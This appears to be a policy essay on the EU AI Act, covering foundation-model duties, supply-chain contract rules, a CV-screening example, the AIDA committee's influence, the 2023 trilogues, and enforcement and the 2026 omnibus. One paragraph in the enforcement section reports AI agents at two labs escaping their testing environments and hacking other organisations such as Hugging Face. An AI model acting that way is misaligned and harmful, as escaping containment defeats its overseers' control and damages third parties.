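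The article applied equally to models sold alone, built into a product, offered as an online service or released under an open-source licence. It had no threshold for size or capability, so a university releasing a modest model for free had the same duties as OpenAI. It was also unclear what "appropriate" levels of interpretability would mean until technical standards defined them, and how much detail a "sufficiently detailed" summary needed.

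Providers that broke these rules faced fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Agence Europe's *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support from European Parliament*. The most serious breaches of the Act carried fines of up to €40 million or 7%. The new AI Office was to monitor foundation models and hold regular talks with their developers.

### Duties along the supply chain

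Article 28b dealt with the model's developer, and Articles 28 and 28a with its relations to companies further down the chain. A company that made a general-purpose system high-risk by substantially modifying it became the provider and took over the provider's duties. The original provider then had to give that company technical documentation, information about the system's capabilities, and technical access or other help. The provider of a foundation model built directly into a high-risk system had the same duty. Recital 60f dealt with models that customers use through an interface on the developer's servers (an API). The developer had to keep cooperating with customers for as long as it provided the service, unless it handed over the model with enough information or restricted the service so that customers could comply without further help.

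Suppliers of other tools and components had to agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on what help they would give. The Commission was to publish voluntary model contract terms, and trade secrets remained protected.

A small company has little chance of negotiating such a contract with a large supplier. Under Article 28a, an unfair term would not bind a small or medium-sized enterprise or a start-up if the other company had imposed it unilaterally. Some terms would always be unfair, such as one excluding the supplier's liability for gross negligence or one giving the supplier the sole right to decide whether its documentation met the contract. A supplier could not pass on its fines under the Act. If the two sides disagreed about whether the supplier had imposed a term, the supplier would have to prove that it had not.

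Article 28a protected small companies only against terms they had tried and failed to negotiate. Under recital 60b, a term that one party offers and the other simply accepts does not count as imposed, so a start-up that clicked "accept" on a developer's standard terms would probably not have been protected.

### One CV-screening tool under three texts

Suppose a large firm sells access to a language model through an API. A start-up uses the model to build a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates, and sells the tool to employers under its own name. Recruitment is one of the uses listed in Annex III, so the start-up is the provider of a high-risk system in all three texts. The texts differ mostly in what they require of the large firm.

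| Text | The firm that sells access to the model | The start-up that sells the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | No binding duties for the model; a recital asks suppliers to cooperate "as appropriate" | All duties of a high-risk provider |
| Council, December 2022 | High-risk requirements, as adapted by the Commission, and help for the start-up, unless the firm has validly excluded high-risk uses | All duties of a high-risk provider |
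| Parliament, June 2023 | Article 28b in every case, plus documentation, technical access and help for the start-up | All duties of a high-risk provider, if the tool poses a significant risk of harm |

Suppose the tool ranks women lower because of patterns in the model's training text. Under the Commission's proposal, the start-up has to find and correct the bias, though it has never seen the training data and can't retrain the model. The start-up depends on the large firm's goodwill or on whatever contract it managed to get.

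The Council's text entitles the start-up to help from the large firm, but the firm can avoid this duty by stating in its instructions that customers must not use the model for recruitment or any other high-risk purpose. If the exclusion is valid and the start-up goes ahead anyway, the start-up is in roughly the same position as under the Commission's proposal. Whether the exclusion is valid depends largely on how strictly regulators interpret "good faith", because a firm that knows its customers are building hiring tools can hardly claim that it doesn't expect the model to be used for recruitment.

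Under Parliament's mandate, the large firm should have examined its data for bias before selling access, and its instructions cannot remove that duty. Sidley expected both companies to count as providers here, one of the model and the other of the system. An employer that uses the tool also has duties, including carrying out the fundamental rights assessment and consulting workers' representatives. The mandate therefore divides the work among three parties and gives most of it to those best placed to do it. The drawback is that the large firm has to comply even if no customer ever uses its model for anything risky.

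### How much of this came from AIDA?

The terms "general purpose", "foundation model" and "language model" do not appear in AIDA's final report. The absence of "foundation model" proves little, since Stanford researchers introduced the term only in August 2021. But OpenAI had presented its language model GPT-3 in 2020, and the Slovenian text had described general-purpose systems four months before AIDA voted. Members may have heard about such models at their hearings, but the closest remarks in the report concern the "resource-intensive character of some large-scale AI applications" (paragraph 183) and the rising cost of training models, which AIDA saw as a problem for universities (paragraph 210).

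In paragraph 15, by contrast, the European Parliament stated that AI "can still only solve clearly defined tasks in domain-specific niches", with chess and image recognition as examples. This was already out of date when AIDA adopted it, because GPT-3 could translate, summarise and answer questions without separate training for each task. In paragraph 16, AIDA described general AI and superintelligence as hypothetical and doubted whether they were achievable. That conflicts less with Article 28b, because a general-purpose model need not match human intelligence and the article did not assume that it would.

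The bigger conflict is over what the law should regulate. AIDA concluded from its case studies that the danger lay not necessarily in "specific AI technologies themselves but their areas of application" (96). It wanted regulation to be proportionate to the risk of a system's use (133), and digital laws to be "technology-neutral" (121). Article 28b regulates one specific technology and applies before there is any use to assess. AIDA left room for exceptions by writing "not necessarily" in paragraph 96 and "not always" in paragraph 133, but it did not name any.

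Other passages fit Article 28b better. AIDA argued that uncertainty about AI's effects obliged lawmakers to take account of the precautionary principle (85). It warned that slow legislation forces policymakers to "play catch up" and to favour rules for uses already on the market (86), which fairly describes what happened to the Commission's proposal. It also asked lawmakers to consider harm to society as well as risks to individuals (97), and Article 28b covers democracy, the rule of law and the environment.

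But AIDA drew different practical conclusions from these concerns. In response to the speed of technology, it proposed better enforcement by courts and regulators, and regulatory sandboxes (129). It also wanted an "exhaustive analysis of proportionality and necessity" before any regulation (86). Parliament did not follow that advice here. *Paving the path* observes that neither Parliament nor the Council gave reasons in their recitals for regulating this particular technology. On the summary of copyrighted training data, AIDA's report discusses patents and how to get more data to AI developers, but not the rights of the people whose works are in the data.

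AIDA's best claim to influence is Article 28a. In paragraph 136 of its report, AIDA called for protection of smaller businesses against dominant firms that lock them in or withhold information, and in paragraph 151 for stronger enforcement of fair contract conditions. Article 28a addresses the same concern, and several of the negotiators had voted for those paragraphs. However, its wording closely follows Article 13 of the Data Act, which the Commission had proposed in February 2022, a month before AIDA's vote. AIDA may have made members more receptive to the rule, but they already had the Commission's text to copy.

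The co-rapporteurs' remarks add little evidence of AIDA's influence. In May 2023 Benifei said that members could be proud of what they had done "in just a few months". Tudorache told Agence Europe that, to set the fines, the negotiators had started from the Commission's proposal and then looked at the EU's recent laws on digital services and digital markets. Neither mentioned AIDA in these remarks. Tudorache credited the committee a month later, but only for preparing lawmakers in general.

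His reassurance to the makers of general-purpose systems in May 2022 is more telling. He had chaired AIDA for 18 months by then, and the committee had held its final vote seven weeks earlier. If its work had persuaded him that such models needed their own rules, he would hardly have promised their makers that they had nothing to fear. He later changed his mind, probably because of the Council's text and ChatGPT. The Council had shown that the Act could cover general-purpose AI, but it still tied the duties to possible high-risk uses. Parliament dropped that link only after ChatGPT was released.

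## What became of the mandate after June 2023, and how AIDA's legacy has been judged

### What the trilogues changed

Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. The plenary approved it on 13 March 2024, as Renew Europe's *AI Act* (2024) reported. The table compares the mandate with the final Act on five subjects. Most of the last column comes from the European Parliament's and the Council's press releases on the deal. *Council of the EU summary of AI Act agreement* (2023), published by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, reproduces the Council's release.

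| Subject | Mandate, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Close to the OECD's | Aligned with the OECD's |
| Real-time biometric identification in public spaces | Ban for everyone, without exceptions | Ban for the police, with three exceptions |
| AI Office | Independent EU body | Part of the Commission |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Duty for organisations that use high-risk systems | Duty for public bodies, private providers of public services, and some banks and insurers |
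| Foundation models | The same duties for every model | Basic duties for every model, stricter ones for the most powerful |

IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* reports that Tudorache named three sticking points in November 2023: biometric identification by the police, governance, and foundation models. The definition of AI was not among them. According to eucrim's *Spotlight AI Act*, the agreed definition stays close to the mandate's wording but adds that an AI system infers from its input how to produce its outputs. This helps to separate AI from simpler software. The EPP thus got the full alignment with the OECD that Voss had asked for in AIDA two years earlier.

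Parliament gave up most of what it had won on biometrics in June. The deal restored, almost unchanged, the three police exceptions the Commission had proposed, for victims, terrorist threats and suspects in serious crimes. It added safeguards requiring prior judicial authorisation and limits on the time and place of use.

Benifei nevertheless said that governments wanting more freedom to profile citizens had hit "an insurmountable wall", while Amnesty International said the EU had "greenlighted dystopian digital surveillance", according to ANSA's *EU reaches historic agreement for world's first AI rules* (2023). Benifei's description fits the other bans better, since Parliament kept those on scraping facial images and on some predictive policing, and the deal also banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. AIDA had avoided the question of real-time identification, so neither side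 could cite its report on that issue.

Tudorache had argued for central enforcement since the early work on the Act. In *The European Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence with MEP Dragos Tudorache*, an interview with the Washington think tank CSIS, he said that 27 regulators would interpret the same rules differently, as had happened with EU data protection law. He also doubted that 27 governments could each recruit enough experts. The final Act leaves most enforcement to national authorities. Parliament did not get the independent body it wanted, but an AI Office inside the Commission supervises general-purpose models, where Tudorache's point about scarce expertise was strongest.

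### France, Germany and Italy against binding rules for foundation models

By autumn 2023, the negotiators were discussing a tiered approach. All providers of foundation models would have transparency duties, and those with the most powerful models would also have to assess systemic risks and undergo audits. At a technical meeting on 10 November, France, Germany and other large member states asked to drop the tiered approach, and Parliament's representatives walked out, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*. Kai Zenner, Voss's digital policy adviser, told IAPP that when he left the room, he would have given the law "maybe 0% or 10% chance" of passing.

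The French and German governments feared for domestic developers such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reports that they and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in a joint paper. Developers would publish model cards, short documents on what a model can do and where it fails. TechInformed quotes the three governments as objecting to "un-tested norms" and arguing that "the inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems", not in the technology.

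This is almost what AIDA had concluded in paragraph 96 of its report. Tudorache and Benifei had both voted for that paragraph, but they were now defending rules for a technology against governments that wanted to regulate only its uses. The governments' concern about cost was reasonable, since Article 28b of the mandate would have placed the same burden on a small European developer as on OpenAI. But a code without outside checks or penalties would have left companies that build on a model dependent on its developer's goodwill. *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), an academic commentary on Verfassungsblog, discussed the governments' refusal in the context of industry lobbying.

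Another technical meeting on 27 November brought no progress, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The December deal kept binding rules but divided them into two tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model has to draw up technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish a detailed summary of the content used for training. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider also has to:

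- evaluate the model and test it adversarially, by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the Commission;
- ensure cybersecurity;
- report on energy efficiency.

Until harmonised standards exist, these providers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. The three governments' codes thus remained, but a law and fines now back them.

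Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong in the stricter tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros, so only a handful of companies had models in this tier at the time. A model below the threshold can also qualify if it has an equivalent impact.

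The threshold also settled a dispute over who should define the most powerful models. The Council wanted the Commission to do so after the Act took effect, while Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act itself, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). The legislators wrote a number into the Act and let the Commission change it as hardware and algorithms improve.

Computation is easy to measure but is a weak guide to what people will do with a model. In the earlier CV-screening example, the large firm would have to provide documentation whatever the size of its model, but it would have to assess and reduce systemic risks only if the model was in the upper tier. Arda (2024), in *Taxonomy to Regulation*, considers the threshold much too high and criticises the exceptions for open-source models, which the mandate had not granted. The two tiers do, however, spare most small developers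 the heaviest duties.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine providers until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the code of practice, but Meta had not. The AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance.

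The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Virkkunen was once a substitute member of AIDA, according to an EPP Group brochure on the committee.

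The hardest case so far concerns incidents in summer 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their testing environments and hacked other organisations, including the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, and he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The Commission questioned both companies in October. In November it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

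As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation or fined anyone under these rules. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings against both companies in December or January, while a Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies. The Act may not cover these incidents, because they happened during testing and it exempts research. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt in October. The Commission could argue that a company that lets a model escape during internal research has failed to assess its risks properly.

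### The 2026 omnibus and the former AIDA members

The rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement in its digital omnibus. Parliament adopted its position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. According to its press release, members set fixed dates to give companies certainty.

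Talks with the Council broke down in April over AI built into products such as medical devices and toys. Parliament wanted to leave more of these products to their own safety laws, and the Council resisted. IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* quotes Van Sparrentak as saying that "Big Tech is probably popping champagne" while companies that had prepared for the rules faced "regulatory chaos".

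The two sides reached a deal on 7 May, and Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Pisonero Hernández's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reported that the Greens and The Left thought the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act at all, while Renew and the groups to the right of the EPP thought the simplification did not go far enough. The amendments are part of the consolidated Act of 27 July 2026, which the European Commission's *Article 51* page uses.

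The European Parliament's *AI Act* press release gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The law also banned "nudifier" apps, which create sexual images of real people without their consent, and exempted machinery from overlapping requirements. It did not postpone the rules on general-purpose models, so the developer of a new language model already has duties under the Act, while a start-up that turns the model into a CV-screening tool will not have to meet the high-risk requirements until December 2027. The fundamental rights impact assessment also starts to apply then, four and a half years after the mandate. Uuk reported in November 2026 that the Commission was still collecting comments on a draft template for it.

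Four former AIDA members who had worked on the original Act returned as shadow rapporteurs: Voss in LIBE, and Benifei, Hahn and Van Sparrentak in IMCO. Agence Europe also lists Pernando Barrena, who had criticised Voss's draft in AIDA for The Left. The two rapporteurs, Arba Kokalari of the EPP and Michael McNamara of Renew, came from outside the committee. Kokalari is not on the EPP Group's list of its AIDA members, and McNamara entered Parliament only in 2024. McNamara and Benifei co-chair Parliament's working group on the Act's implementation. Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026) mentions McNamara's role.

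Tudorache left Parliament in 2024, so he had no vote on the omnibus. He has continued to speak publicly about the Act, for example in CSIS's *The European Perspective on AI Governance with Dragoș Tudorache*, a podcast episode on the Act's timetable, the future of the AI Office and AI's energy needs.

### Judgments of AIDA's legacy

AIDA's members tend to describe it as a place where they learned about AI and formed a common view. Tudorache, a lawyer who says he doesn't know "that much about the technicalities of AI", told CSIS it was "a good place to educate ourselves as legislators". The day after the plenary adopted the AIDA report, the ALDE Party's *European Parliament endorses roadmap for EU leadership on AI* (2022) quoted Hahn as saying it was "crucial to implement the main takeaways in the upcoming AI Act". Voss and Maydell later wrote in the EPP Group's brochure that AIDA's roadmap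 "strongly shaped the Parliament's stances on AI".

This view has some merit. Parliament's negotiators stayed united when three large governments tried to remove the rules on foundation models, and it probably helped that several of them had spent 18 months listening to the same experts. Many were still working on AI law in 2026. But they may have joined AIDA because they already cared about the subject. Tudorache became interested in AI in 2015 and entered Parliament in 2019 determined to work on regulating it, according to Romania Insider's *Romanian member of the European Parliament spearheading EU’s regulation of AI*. He says he pushed for the committee, so he would very likely have sought the AI Act file without it.

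The EPP brochure is weaker evidence because it is partly campaign material from 2024. Its examples of AIDA's influence include regulatory sandboxes, people's right to know when they are dealing with AI, and the OECD definition, all of which had earlier sources. In the foreword, the group's chairman, Manfred Weber, connects AIDA's work with guardrails for ChatGPT, which OpenAI released eight months after the committee closed.

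It may be fairer to judge AIDA as a competitiveness programme, since Parliament had asked it to study growth and business value. Science Business summarised the 2022 report mostly as a list of demands about money and research: raising AI investment from €14 billion to €20 billion by the end of the decade, simpler research grants, more university posts with adequate salaries, and new AI data centres. Voss told the outlet that "the number one barrier certainly is market fragmentation", while Tudorache emphasised that AI was "geopolitical". The AI Act sets rules for AI systems and models, so it was never going to contain a research budget or a plan for university posts, and comparing the report with the mandate leaves out much of what AIDA wanted. However, some of this was already happening without AIDA. Vestager said at the time that the Commission was working on a network of AI excellence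 centres.

The omnibus may be a late success for this agenda, but that is only an inference. Kokalari's promise to cut red tape resembles Voss's 2021 draft, and Voss helped to negotiate the new law. However, neither Kokalari nor McNamara mentioned AIDA in their statements on the final vote, and the missing standards are enough to explain the delay.

Scholarship on the Act gives more support to the view that AIDA made little difference. Arda attributes formal agenda-setting power to the Commission and the European Council of national leaders, and describes how ChatGPT intensified concern about AI. A legal commentary, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, likewise connects the rules on general-purpose models with the rapid spread of generative AI. When Tudorache, Benifei and Zenner discussed the deadlock with IAPP in November 2023, their reported remarks covered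 member states and AI policy in other countries but did not mention AIDA.

These accounts explain fairly well how subjects entered the law, but they do not show whether AIDA made its members better negotiators. No study appears to have isolated the committee's effect. A researcher could start by comparing the AI Act amendments of AIDA's members with those of colleagues in the same political groups who never sat on it.
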